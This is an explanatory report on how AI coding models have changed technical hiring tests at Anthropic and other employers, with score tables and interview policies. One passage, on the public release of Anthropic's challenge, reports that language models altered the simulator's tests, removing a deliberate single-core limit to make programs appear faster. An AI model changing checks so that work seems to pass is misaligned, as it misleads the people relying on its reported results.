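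A simplified example shows how a program can save time. Suppose each item needs one cycle to load from memory, one for a calculation and one to store the result. Handling 256 items one after another takes 768 cycles. But the chip has separate units for these jobs, so a better program loads the third item while it calculates with the second and stores the first, and finishes in 258 cycles. If each instruction can also handle eight items at once, the 256 items become 32 groups, and the program needs only 34 cycles. The real test is harder because items take different branches of the tree, so the data they need is scattered around memory, and because candidates have to manage the chip's small working memory by hand.

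Hume wanted the test to produce a wide range of scores and to have more depth than even a strong candidate could exhaust. He avoided problems that depend on a single insight, because who finds it is largely a matter of luck. He also based the problem on a tree rather than a neural network, since most performance engineers had not worked on deep learning and could learn it on the job.

Candidates could use AI, which was an exception to Anthropic's usual rule. Its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) bars candidates from using Claude in take-home tests unless the company indicates otherwise. Hume reasoned that AI would struggle to finish a long problem alone, so candidates would still have to show their own skill.

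Letting candidates use AI makes Claude's own score matter far more than it does in a supervised interview without AI. Anyone who can start Claude Code can get the score it reaches unaided, so that score becomes the minimum. The test can still rank people who score higher, but it stops working once Claude alone reaches the employer's hiring threshold.

### The first two versions

The first version gave candidates four hours. They started by fixing a bug, which tested whether they could build their own debugging tools. As a warm-up, they spread the work over several processor cores. They then chose between packing more instructions into each cycle and handling many items per instruction.

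One person from the Twitter group scored far above everyone else. Soon after joining in February 2024, he found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Hume takes this as a sign that the test was predictive, though one excellent hire is weak evidence. It is more informative that several of the team's best engineers came straight from university with little on their CVs to recommend them. Anthropic might well have turned them down without the test. But Hume gives no figures for how the other hires turned out.

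About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and Anthropic hired most of its performance engineering team through it. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which produced a faster program than almost any candidate had managed in four hours. He gives no cycle counts for this version.

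The test was still somewhat useful at that point because Anthropic hires only a few per cent of the people who take it. For example, if Claude alone outscores 900 of 1,000 candidates and those 900 all submit Claude's work, they tie. The other 100 still get a range of higher scores, so the company can choose its few dozen hires from that group.

For the second version, Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the new starting point. Candidates received a program that took 18,532 cycles, about eight times faster than the one in the later public release. Hume tidied the code, added features to the chip and removed the multicore warm-up, which Claude had already solved. He put more weight on clever ideas and less on debugging and the amount of code. He also cut the time limit to two hours because candidates had trouble finding four free hours, which delayed hiring by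 weeks.

The best score in those two hours was around 1,790 cycles, by a person who used Claude 4 heavily and steered it closely. Opus 4 alone reached only 2,164 cycles, even after many hours. The person's steering evidently improved the result a good deal, and a test that allows AI should measure that skill.

The second version lasted several months. Hume then watched an unreleased Claude Opus 4.5 work on it in Claude Code. The model passed the threshold for candidates in under an hour, then stopped where most people do, treating memory speed as a limit it could not get past. Hume told it what cycle count was possible, and it found the trick that gets around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human score.

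Opus 4.5 achieved that match partly because of a hint from the person who wrote the test. But it had already passed before the hint, which is a more serious problem for an employer because a candidate who understood nothing about the chip could now pass by waiting for the model to finish. In a more rigorous trial, in which Anthropic's test software gave the model extra computing power, it reduced the count to 1,579 cycles in two hours.

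Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced that the model had "scored higher than any human candidate ever" within the time limit. According to a footnote, this result was selected from several attempts. A person gets only one attempt, so the comparison with human candidates is a little unfair. This matters less for hiring, because a candidate could also run several copies of Claude and submit the best result.

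### Puzzles in place of real work

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He did not want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce, and partly because people still did vital work with Claude at Anthropic and should be able to show their worth in the same conditions. Others suggested passing only candidates who did substantially better than Claude Code alone. Hume objected that people typically spend half of the two hours reading the problem, so a candidate trying to steer Claude would always be catching up with what it had just done, and the best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

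Hume first tried another realistic problem, based on one of the harder optimisations he had done at Anthropic. The task was to transpose data, or turn rows into columns, on a chip whose memory has separate banks. Requests sent to the same bank at once have to queue, so their order matters. Opus 4.5 rearranged the entire computation so that the data did not need transposing, which Hume had not thought of. He changed the problem to rule this out, and the model still solved it when he gave it more time to think.

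Hume concluded that the problem was too familiar. Engineers have struggled with bank conflicts on many kinds of chip, and Claude had learned from what they wrote. Hume had worked out his solution from first principles, but Claude didn't need to. Realistic problems are likely to have this weakness, because when many engineers meet a problem at work, some of them publish solutions.

The third version therefore uses problems that hardly anyone meets at work. Hume took the idea from the programming games of the studio Zachtronics. In *Shenzhen I/O*, for example, each chip holds only about ten instructions and can store one or two numbers. A player who has no room to store whether a lamp is on might write two short loops, one that runs while the lamp is on and one that runs while it is off. The loop that is running then shows whether the lamp is on. Hume's puzzles have a similarly tiny set of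 instructions, and candidates try to solve them with as few instructions as possible.

Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried, which was of medium difficulty. He wrote more puzzles, and colleagues who knew them less well than he did confirmed that people could still beat the model. He deliberately supplied no debugging tools. Candidates can add a few print statements or have an AI model build an interactive debugger in minutes, and the test partly measures which they choose.

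Using several puzzles should also make scores less dependent on luck. If a candidate has a 60% chance of solving any one puzzle, a one-puzzle test gives a score of either 0% or 100%. With ten independent puzzles, the score usually falls within about 15 percentage points of 60%.

The new test is less realistic. Hume had wanted the test to give candidates a taste of the job, and he writes that he is sad to have lost this, but that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". The earlier formula for validity shows why he might accept the loss. Suppose that in the realistic test, score and skill at first correlated 0.8, and skill and performance 0.6, for a validity of 0.48. Once most candidates can submit Claude's work, the correlation between score and skill might drop to 0.1, and the validity to 0.06. Puzzles that measure a less relevant skill, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.4, would have a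 validity of 0.32. These numbers are invented, but they show that a less realistic test can be a much better choice.

Hume also argues, more ambitiously, that the new test works "because it simulates novel work". If Claude handles every problem that resembles something already published, people are left with the unfamiliar ones, and an odd puzzle may resemble those more closely than a textbook optimisation does.

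This is partly true, but Hume's description of the job is evidence against it. He writes that performance engineers at Anthropic now mostly do hard debugging, design systems, check that they work correctly and simplify Claude's code. Most of that has little in common with writing a program in as few instructions as possible. He says the engineers' work is difficult to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background, so he may have chosen the puzzles mainly because he could score them. The puzzles may also favour people who have played Zachtronics games, although one of his original aims was to avoid rewarding specialised knowledge.

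His early evidence is encouraging but limited. Puzzle scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, and one of his most capable colleagues outscored every candidate. But the correlation doesn't measure how well candidates later perform at Anthropic, and the company can already see much of their past work on a CV. The first version had been especially valuable for graduates whose CVs showed little, and a comparison with past work provides very little evidence of how well the puzzles identify strong candidates in that group.

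### The original test without a time limit

Anthropic released the original task in January 2026 for anyone to try, with no time limit. The public version has the first test's slow starting program but the second test's instructions and single processor core, so its scores are comparable with the second test's. The company invited people who got below 1,487 cycles, the best Claude result when Opus 4.5 launched, to send in their code and a CV.

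The table combines the scores that Anthropic (2026) published with the code and later ones from Paradigm. Lower is better.

| Who or what | Time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Best human in the timed test (approximate) | 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in an ordinary Claude Code session | 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with extra computing power | 2 hours | 1,579 |
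| Claude Opus 4.5 with extra computing power | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with improved test software | Many hours | 1,363 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Paradigm) | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Paradigm) | 4 hours | 999 |
| Best human without a time limit | Unlimited | Undisclosed |

In January, the best human solution was still substantially faster than anything Claude had produced, though Anthropic would not say by how much. People lost to Claude within two hours but beat it when given longer, partly because they needed time to understand the problem. An hour spent understanding it takes up half of a two-hour test but little of a week. Opus 4.5 gained little from extra time, improving its score by less than 6% when given 11.5 hours instead of 2. The strongest human entries included whole compilers written for the task, which few people could finish in an afternoon.

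The launch announcement seems to conflict with this, because its footnote says Opus 4.5 "matched the best-ever human candidate" when it had no time limit. Both can be true if the footnote compares the model with the best person in the two-hour test, which would fit the scores in the table.

The public version was not easy for outsiders, even with AI. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo describes getting stuck at about 2,700 cycles while pasting questions into a chatbot. The chatbot made more mistakes as the program got faster, and correcting them taught Tejo a good deal about the problem.

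On the first day, every entry below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. Anthropic describes one way this happens. The simulator contains code for several cores, but the company deliberately limits it to one. A model spreads the work over several cores, gets no improvement, treats the limit as a bug and changes it. The program then appears to run several times faster. A candidate who submitted such a result had failed to check Claude's work, and checking it is now part of the job for Hume's engineers.

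Humans led in January but may no longer. Fable 5's score of 999 is 27% lower than the best score Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.5, and it came from a single four-hour run without human help. Without the best human score, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether humans or models are ahead. Paradigm warns that its figures for models are single results that others might not reproduce. The task and many people's solutions had also been public for months before the run, so Fable 5 may have seen some of them in training.

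Anthropic does not appear to have announced whether later models can solve the third version, or whether the team still uses it. The company was still advertising for performance engineers in August 2026, but the advert does not describe the interview stages. The first version lasted about a year and a half and the second only several months, so the Claude models of December 2026 can probably solve the third, whose puzzles were chosen because Opus 4.5 failed them. Elicit calls this the "treadmill problem". One of its staff wrote a new take-home challenge in 2025, and Opus 4.5 came out soon afterwards and solved nearly all of it at the first attempt.

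### Why one team kept its test

Hume made his test harder for AI, while Rieseberg concluded that he could no longer learn anything from his and stopped giving it. They differed partly because performance engineering suits this kind of test unusually well. A program that takes 1,500 cycles is better than one that takes 1,800, and there is nearly always room for further improvement. But once a search box on a web page filters the list correctly, candidates' versions differ only in how pleasant they are to use and whether the page needed a search box at all. Rieseberg could have set a larger, vaguer task and allowed candidates to use Claude, but he would have had to score it largely by judgement.

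Small technical gains are also worth more on some teams than on others. Cutting a few per cent from the running time of a program that uses thousands of chips saves a great deal of money, so Anthropic has good reason to look for the rare person who can improve on Claude's code. On a product team, a slightly more elegant React component is worth much less than a good decision about what to build.

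Hume spent two weeks designing the test and more time rewriting it later, but more than 1,000 candidates took it. A manager filling a few posts would find that much work harder to justify, especially if the next model might make the test obsolete within months.

But the difference in jobs does not explain everything, because Hume's team also kept a test that Claude could pass. In 2023 he wrote a question for live interviews that depended more on problem-solving than on knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second, but the team was still using the question in January 2026 because its other live questions were no more resistant to AI. Interviewers can watch candidates in a live interview, so Claude's ability does not set a minimum score as it does in a take-home test that allows AI. Hume had to change the take-home test as soon as Claude could pass it. The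 same problem would have made Rieseberg's small coding challenges useless only if candidates could use Claude in them. If they could not, his decision depends on his view that the job has changed.

The two decisions are also at least nine months apart. Hume was writing about Opus 4.5, and Rieseberg dropped his interviews after several stronger models had come out. Hume may have since reached a similar conclusion, or he may be working on a fourth version of the test.

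## What Anthropic asks of applicants across the company

Hume and Rieseberg each decided what to test in applicants to their own teams. Applicants to every team have to follow Anthropic's rules on using Claude and go through an interview about their values. The company does not seem to have published any rule that requires teams to give a coding interview or stops them from dropping one.

### Where candidates may use Claude

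Anthropic sets a separate rule for each stage of hiring.

| Stage | May the candidate use Claude? |
|---|---|
| CV and application questions | Yes, to improve a first draft that the candidate wrote |
| Preparing for interviews | Yes, and Anthropic encourages it |
| Take-home tests | No, unless Anthropic says otherwise |
| Live interviews | No, unless Anthropic says otherwise |

A candidate who led a move to a new software platform may ask Claude how to quantify the benefit. But candidates may not have Claude invent experience, or write their code in an assessment without explicit permission.

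The rule on applications used to be stricter. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was telling people not to use AI in their applications, and in July it reported that the company had changed its mind. The July story dates the ban to May, but the February story shows that it already existed by then. The current wording dates from 10 July 2025. Anthropic was still using it in June 2026, although Hume had needed to replace his take-home test between those dates. The company plans to review the rules regularly as AI improves, but it is unclear whether it has changed them since Rieseberg dropped his coding interviews.

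The rule on live interviews made the news in May 2026, when it was already ten months old. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which draws on a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes up to five rounds of interviews and tests, with AI banned "unless explicitly stated otherwise". This agrees with Anthropic's own wording. In June, *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网, turned this into five rounds with AI banned throughout, leaving out the exception. Teams do use the exception, as Hume did when he let candidates work with Claude on his take-home test.

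Rieseberg doesn't say whether candidates could use Claude in his React challenge, but by default they could not. That makes it more likely that his decision depends on his view that the job has changed.

Anthropic keeps AI out of live interviews because it wants to see how candidates think through problems in real time. This can make sense even on a team where Claude writes all the code, as long as the problems call for thinking that engineers still do themselves.

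### What interviewers write about the people they hire

The best evidence on what Anthropic's interviewers look for is the study by Wilmers and colleagues, which the company published eleven days before Rieseberg's essay. The researchers had data that outsiders rarely see. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, lists employment records, logs of AI use, output figures for several kinds of job, a staff survey, Slack activity, calendars and interviewers' scorecards. The researchers also interviewed 17 employees to help interpret the numbers.

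Interviewers record their assessment of each candidate on a form called a scorecard. The researchers used an automatic classifier to identify which skills interviewers mentioned in the scorecards of several thousand people hired since 2024. For example, an interviewer might write, "Asked the agent for a plan, then threw out its cache because the data changes every minute." A classifier would probably count that as a mention of both AI tools and judgement. Counting these mentions over time shows which subjects interviewers now write about more often.

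According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), the share of assessments that mention skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to about 15% for technical jobs, and from about 7% to about 28% for non-technical ones. In technical hiring, mentions of autonomy and judgement were among the fastest-growing, while mentions of domain expertise (knowledge of a particular field, such as databases) declined. The article gives no percentages for these three subjects, so the size of the changes is unclear. In non-technical hiring, interviewers wrote more about awareness of customers and commitment to the company's mission, and less about skill in carrying out tasks.

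Managers described a similar change when the company surveyed them in April 2026. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the finding that a majority were "hiring for a different set of skills due to AI". Hume's team was looking for performance engineers, and one employee told the researchers that Claude had helped such engineers so much that the kind of person the company wanted changed almost overnight.

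A hiring manager told the researchers that domain expertise might matter less because he expects models to remain better in some fields than in others, so he wants people who can move between fields. Suppose a team has a database specialist and an engineer who learns new systems quickly. If the next model can do most database work but is weak at networking, the second engineer can switch to networking within weeks, while the specialist may have less to do. Rieseberg similarly writes in his essay that an engineer's impact now depends less on years of accumulated knowledge of frameworks and libraries.

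The 15% figure for AI tools is surprisingly low for a company where Claude writes most of the code. The ban on AI in live interviews probably explains part of this, since interviewers can hardly comment on how well someone uses Claude if they never see it. They can ask about it, and perhaps they do so more often in non-technical interviews, which are more conversational.

The 15% of scorecards could also cover a larger share of hires. If each hire has five scorecards, 15% is an average of 0.75 per person. Interviewers might have mentioned AI tools once each for 75% of hires, or on all five scorecards for 15% of them. So Anthropic could be checking most technical hires for the skill, or only a small minority.

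#### Mentions and decisions

Counting what interviewers mention doesn't show what decides an offer. A note that a candidate "leaned on Claude too heavily" counts as a mention of AI tools just as praise does. The researchers also looked only at scorecards of people who were hired. If interviewers praise the judgement of 60% of the people Anthropic hires and 60% of those it rejects, judgement had no visible effect on who got an offer. If they praise the judgement of only 20% of those rejected, it probably mattered a great deal. Anthropic presumably has the rejected candidates' scorecards, and comparing the two groups would be much more informative than following the successful group alone.

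Some of the shift may come from a change in whom Anthropic hires, since the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and interviewers probably expect more autonomy from senior people. Suppose interviewers kept the same criteria throughout and mentioned autonomy on 30% of scorecards for junior hires and 50% for everyone else. The change in hiring alone would then raise the overall share from about 45% to 48%. However, it could not explain the rise in mentions of AI tools. Even if interviewers never mentioned AI tools when assessing juniors, the new mix would have raised the share of technical scorecards mentioning them from 5% to only about 6%.

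Note-taking may have changed too. Anthropic uses Claude to transcribe interviews and help develop interview questions, though it says it does not let Claude make hiring decisions. Interviewers with a transcript may write longer assessments that mention every subject more often. But longer assessments alone would not reduce mentions of domain expertise relative to autonomy and judgement, so that relative shift is better evidence than a rise in mentions of any single subject.

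An outside count of Anthropic's engineers, however, suggests that the company values technical expertise. Machine Heart's *Anthropic's Hiring Secret* describes how a researcher who goes by seb collected 5,306 LinkedIn profiles that list Anthropic as the current employer and picked out 1,680 engineers. Most were senior and had long experience with infrastructure, the systems that other software runs on, and many came from Google and other large technology companies. The evidence is limited, since people write their own profiles and the count leaves out applicants whom Anthropic turned down.

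Both findings can be right. If recruiters mainly invite people with ten years of infrastructure work, expertise no longer distinguishes the interviewees, and interviewers will write about something that does. Recruiters could then be choosing people for their expertise while the scorecards are mostly about autonomy and judgement. This matters for Rieseberg's team because a manager can more safely drop a coding test when an applicant's record is already strong evidence of coding skill.

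All of the internal evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which tripled in size within a year and has released no raw data. Anthropic also sells the product it credits with the change, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers told the Guardian they doubted the company's motives. The findings on hiring criteria are less open to this suspicion than most, because a company trying to advertise Claude would be unlikely to reveal that about 85% of its technical assessments do not mention AI tools.

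### Questions about motives and values

Every applicant has what Anthropic calls a culture interview. Mills (2026) described it in *Scoop*, which the news site Axios published in August 2026. An employee nominated for the task conducts the interview. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Interviewers also ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

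Accounts differ on when Anthropic began asking the question about shares. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, while posts on Blind, an anonymous site where people discuss their workplaces, indicate that candidates heard it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one", so the interview may be older than the question. Another former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers but does not fully script them, which would explain why some candidates remember a stock crash and others a more general question about safety and revenue.

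The culture interview therefore falls short of a structured interview, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by the same criteria. If one candidate has to imagine losing a fortune and another with the same views only has to discuss a trade-off in the abstract, their answers are hard to compare fairly.

The question about shares is also easy to answer insincerely. A candidate risks nothing by saying they would accept the loss, and getting the job can be worth a great deal. Lerner, whose company sells practice interviews, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars on preparation makes sense if it raises a person's salary by $200,000. Anthropic even encourages candidates to ask Claude what the company values in the people it hires, and those who do will have a good idea of which answer the interviewer hopes to hear.

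One anonymous poster on Blind wrote that they told an interviewer they would be unhappy if the shares went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is a single post, and the interviewer may have disliked something else. But if candidates lose marks for such frank answers, the question partly selects for people who have been coached to avoid them.

Asking about a real moral quandary is probably more useful, because the candidate has to supply details and defend a choice. 虎嗅网 describes interviewers who keep asking why candidates made past decisions and give credit for well-argued criticism of Anthropic. An invented story is harder to keep up under that kind of questioning than a claim not to care about money.

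According to 虎嗅网, the interviewer can come from any department and can veto someone who has passed every technical round. Technical skill therefore can't make up for a bad result in this interview, as it could if Anthropic added the scores from each stage together. 虎嗅网 also reports that 80% of employees stay for at least two years, the highest rate among comparable AI companies. This is weak evidence that the interview picks committed people, because employees whose shares were rising quickly also had a financial reason to stay.

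Mills also reports that Anthropic does not negotiate pay, which may reveal more about applicants' motives than the question about shares does. The policy gives people who want to use one employer's offer to raise another's some reason to go elsewhere. Someone who turns down a higher bid gives up money, which is better evidence of commitment than an answer in an interview. But the pay is high enough that plenty of people who care mainly about money would still accept the first offer.

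Chief executive Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source who spoke to Axios. The company's stock market listing had already made hundreds of people millionaires when *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reported that Amodei wants new hires to care about more than money and to explain their decision to the companies they turned down.

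All candidates have the culture interview, so Rieseberg's presumably still do. It doesn't assess whether they can build software, so it cannot replace the coding interview. But without the coding interview, more of the decision depends on stages that interviewers score by judgement.

### Trials on the platform engineering team

Lesse's platform engineering team is also trying new interviews in which candidates review code that an agent wrote, or use an agent to build a system. She described the change on Orosz's podcast on 25 November, and 凤凰网's *AI时代靠什么升职？* (2026) summarises her remarks from a Business Insider report. In a review, an interviewer might present a search box that works well with 20 test documents but downloads the whole list again at every keystroke. A candidate who checked only that the filter worked would miss the repeated downloads and approve the code.

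Lesse's team made the change because some candidates did very well in the other parts of the interview and badly when they had to write code by hand in front of an interviewer. That alone does not show that the coding test was at fault, because any two imperfect tests will give different results for some people. If scores in two stages correlate at 0.4, about 28% of candidates in the top fifth on one will be in the bottom half on the other, even when both stages are useful.

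Her observation would be stronger evidence if such cases had become more common as engineers stopped writing code by hand. An engineer who has spent a year directing agents may be out of practice at coding a solution by hand in under an hour, and a test that penalises them for it measures recent practice. The best evidence would come from hiring some of these candidates and seeing how they do. Lesse does not say in 凤凰网's account whether her team has done so.

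Her team also no longer finds the time a project took useful when considering an engineer for promotion, because agents have shortened projects so much. It now looks more at results such as faster responses from a service or fewer outages, which Lesse says depend increasingly on coordinating people and agents. A coding test that once predicted how quickly someone would finish a project may not predict whether they prevent an outage. Lesse adds that senior engineers' work varies so much that the team is still working out how to judge its complexity. Until it does, it will have trouble checking whether any interview, including the new ones, works.

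The trials are compatible with Anthropic's rules, because a team can tell candidates that they may use Claude. So is Rieseberg's decision, since the rules cover the use of AI in an assessment but don't specify which assessments a team gives. His reasons also match what managers elsewhere in the company say they now look for. But he has gone further than Lesse or Hume, who changed their tests, by dropping his without a replacement. That looks like one manager's version of a wider shift in priorities, and there is no sign that Anthropic has told other teams to follow him.

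## How other employers have changed or kept their coding tests

When Rieseberg announced that he had dropped coding interviews, he asked other managers whether they had found anything better. Most employers that have described their methods still ask candidates to work on code. Some now let candidates use AI, and others have tightened supervision to prevent it.

### Responses to the essay

Jaana Dogan, the Google engineer whose reply TechSpot reported, said she would rather watch candidates work with coding agents because she learns more about their coding skills that way. She was stating her own preference, not Google's policy.

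Her method depends on watching candidates work as much as on letting them use agents. Two candidates might each ask an agent to add a search function to a document app and finish with the same working code. One may have noticed that the agent's first version showed people documents they had no permission to read, and had the agent fix it. The other may never have thought about permissions, but the agent happened to get them right. An interviewer who saw only the finished code would score the two equally.

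Laurie Voss replied on the blog Seldo. Voss has argued against coding interviews for more than a decade and agrees that they are finished, but objects to managers who now hire for "hunger" and "taste" without being able to define either. Voss adds that "hunger" sounds like a code word for youth, which employers cannot legally hire for.

The complaint about taste applies to Rieseberg, who looks for it in portfolios and has published no way of scoring it. The complaint about hunger is less fair to him, because his essay uses the word to describe people who did well after they were hired. He also calls "junior" the wrong word for readers who may only lack status or power. Still, a manager who believes that hunger matters more than tenure may well start looking for it in interviews. Voss proposes an interview in which a language model plays a customer, but thinks the industry is still working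 out what to do.

### What ZipRecruiter's survey covers

ZipRecruiter economist Nicole Bachaud gave The Register figures from the company's October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers. According to TechSpot, 62.5% of employers in the information sector require formal skills tests as part of the initial application, and around 70% have moved such tests to proctored or in-person sessions to stop candidates from using AI. In a proctored test, a person or monitoring software supervises the candidate, often through their camera and screen.

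The 62.5% figure is weaker evidence about coding interviews than it seems. In official US statistics, the information sector includes film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies as well as software publishers. Firms that write custom software are counted under professional services. If ZipRecruiter uses the same categories, some of these tests have nothing to do with code. The figure also covers tests given when candidates apply, often before they have met anyone, whereas Rieseberg dropped an interview.

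It is unclear which employers the 70% covers. If it means 70% of the information-sector employers that test at application, about 44% of employers in that sector (0.625 × 0.70) give a supervised test at that stage. If it means 70% of all employers that give skills tests, it mostly describes other industries. It could also mean 70% of all 1,500 employers, which would make supervised testing far more common.

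Sampling error also matters, because only some of the 1,500 employers are in the information sector. If 100 are, the 62.5% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

For the previous year's survey, ZipRecruiter (2025) polled more than 1,500 people who work in recruitment, in September 2025. According to HR Dive, 38% of companies planned to use assessments to evaluate skills earlier in the hiring process. That fits with more testing at application, but the surveys aren't directly comparable because planning to test earlier is different from requiring applicants to take a test.

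Bachaud's figures show how many employers test applicants. They don't measure whether the tests work, so they don't contradict Rieseberg. An employer that moves a test into a supervised room presumably believes an honest score is still useful, which Rieseberg no longer believes about his own test.

### Canva

Canva, which makes online design software, replaced a coding round more than a year before Rieseberg dropped his. The old round tested engineers on computer science fundamentals, mainly algorithms and data structures, and candidates had to write the code themselves. Staff then tried the questions on AI tools, which produced correct, well-documented answers in seconds. In June 2025 the company announced that it now expected candidates for backend, frontend and machine learning jobs to use AI in technical interviews.

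The old round might have asked candidates to program Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules. For the new kind of problem, Newton gives the example of a system for managing take-offs and landings at a busy airport in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*. The airport question leaves out nearly all the important details, so a candidate has to find out how many runways there are, whether a plane low on fuel may go ahead of others, and what should happen when a runway closes.

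Candidates bring the AI tools they prefer, such as Copilot, Cursor or Claude. In *AI Interview Success*, Hörnlund (2025) explains from an interviewer's side that Canva assesses how candidates break down an unclear problem, whether they understand and can defend the code, and how well they use AI without letting it make the decisions. When the interviewer asks a question, candidates should say what they think before asking the AI.

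Hörnlund also describes candidates who do badly. Some show off clever prompting and lose sight of the task, some accept code quickly to pack in more features, and some leave nearly everything to the AI.

Newton wrote that the new problems could not be solved with a single prompt, but that is probably no longer true. Coding agents in December 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day, and one could very likely build a working airport system from a single sentence by guessing the missing details. The interview can still assess candidates because Canva scores their questions and decisions, rather than mainly the finished program, which would reflect the AI's work.

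Some of Canva's engineers worried that the company was replacing rigorous interviews with "vibe-coding sessions", in which people prompt an AI and hardly look at the code. According to Newton, they changed their minds once they heard that technical depth was still an absolute requirement.

Newton reports "strong predictive signals about candidate performance" but gives no figures, and the announcement came soon after a pilot. Newton also reports that candidates with little experience of AI often struggled, and thinks they lacked the judgement to guide the AI or to notice poor suggestions. But some may just have been new to the tools, which a good engineer can learn on the job. Canva tells candidates in advance to practise, which should reduce this problem.

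Shopify, which makes software for online shops, also lets candidates use whatever AI they like. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Orosz that candidates without an AI assistant usually do much worse than those with one. But he has also watched engineers prompt repeatedly to correct a mistake they could have fixed by changing one character. He wants people to use AI for 90% to 95% of the work and to be able to step in for the rest.

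### Meta

In October 2025, Meta began rolling out a change that lets candidates use AI in one of its two onsite coding rounds, and left the other unchanged. 404 Media's *Meta Is Going to Let Job Candidates Use AI During Coding Tests* revealed the plan that July, reporting that the company was asking employees to volunteer for mock interviews. A spokesperson quoted in HR Grapevine's *Meta to let candidates use AI during coding interviews* (2025) said the trial should be "no surprise", since Meta wants its engineers to use AI in their daily work.

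In an internal message, Meta gave two reasons for the new round. The round resembles the environment that future employees will work in, and it "makes LLM-based cheating less effective".

*Meta's AI-Enabled Coding Interview*, by Evan King, is the fullest account of the round and is based on conversations with candidates. King is a former Meta engineer whose company, Hello Interview, sells interview preparation. The candidate has 60 minutes to work on an unfamiliar project of several files, with an AI assistant in a chat panel. The assistant can read the files but cannot edit them, so the candidate has to type or paste in any code it suggests.

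The work has three phases. The candidate finds and fixes a bug, then writes the main feature, which takes an estimated 120 lines or more, and finally makes the program handle larger inputs. One of the exercises is to choose words from a list that together cover as many different letters as possible. In its last phase, one data file has many short words and another has fewer but much longer ones, and a method that suits one file may be slow on the other. Candidates who recognised this and explained the trade-off scored well even if they had no time to write both methods.

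Interviewers score problem solving, code quality, verification and communication, as they do in Meta's traditional coding interviews. Danit Nativ Navon, an engineering manager at Meta, said in a talk reported by LeadDev that this surprised her. If the same criteria still work, Meta presumably thinks the old interview measured useful skills in an outdated setting, which is a milder view than Rieseberg's.

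Knowledge of algorithms still helps in the new round. King advises candidates to practise hard LeetCode problems without AI, partly because those who recognise the right method at once have more time left. One candidate who did so explained the whole approach, used the AI only to write a standard data structure, and finished all three phases in 40 minutes.

Meta's candidates get mixed messages about how much to use the AI assistant. In *Using AI in Meta's AI-assisted coding interview (with real prompts and examples)*, Wahome writes that Meta officially tells candidates the assistant is optional and using it doesn't affect their result, but doubts that this is true in practice. A source inside Meta told King that candidates "should use AI", while a recruiter warned that they could lose marks for relying on it too heavily.

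Such confusion can distort scores. Researchers at Cornell University and Fujitsu Research of America ran 12 simulated AI-assisted interviews involving 16 software engineers. According to LeadDev, some candidates rushed to use the AI because they thought speed would look productive, while their interviewers wanted them to understand the task and give clear explanations.

The assistant may also vary. Several candidates told King that it was much less helpful in the real interview than in Meta's practice environment. One watched Claude Sonnet repeatedly get a simple maze problem wrong, although it had worked "brilliantly in practice". But another candidate's assistant pointed out a bug without being asked. King's leading theory is that Meta instructs the assistant not to give away bugs or complete solutions. That would keep the test difficult but make it less like the job, where Claude isn't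 told to withhold bugs.

Allowing AI also doesn't stop candidates from memorising questions. An internal source estimated that Meta has only about nine problems for this round, and King's site lists the ones candidates report most often. If Meta picks from nine at random, a candidate who has practised five of them has a 56% chance of getting a familiar one.

Meta does not appear to have published any comparison of how people hired through the two kinds of round go on to perform.

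### Google

Google's pilot centers on a new *code comprehension* round, in which candidates get an existing code base and have to find bugs, improve its performance and show that they understand it. Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*, citing an internal document seen by Business Insider, says Google planned to allow AI in this round from the second half of 2026. The pilot covers junior and mid-level jobs on selected US teams. By the start of November, Voss was describing the pilot as under way.

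Candidates may use only Gemini, Google's own model. Exponent's *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026) quotes the document as listing "AI fluency, including prompt engineering, output validation, and debugging skills" among the skills interviewers assess. For early-career applicants, a session on open-ended engineering problems replaces one traditional technical interview. Google's long-running interview on leadership and culture adds a discussion of the design of something the candidate has built.

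These changes leave some traditional interviews in place. Google has also gone back to meeting more candidates in person. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company wanted to make sure "the fundamentals are there". By April 2026 he was reporting that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, but the company apparently still checks candidates' fundamentals.

Employers can also test code comprehension without AI. An applicant for an engineering manager job told Exponent that he had 45 minutes to review and fix more than 200 lines of broken code in a Google Doc, with no AI and no way to run the code.

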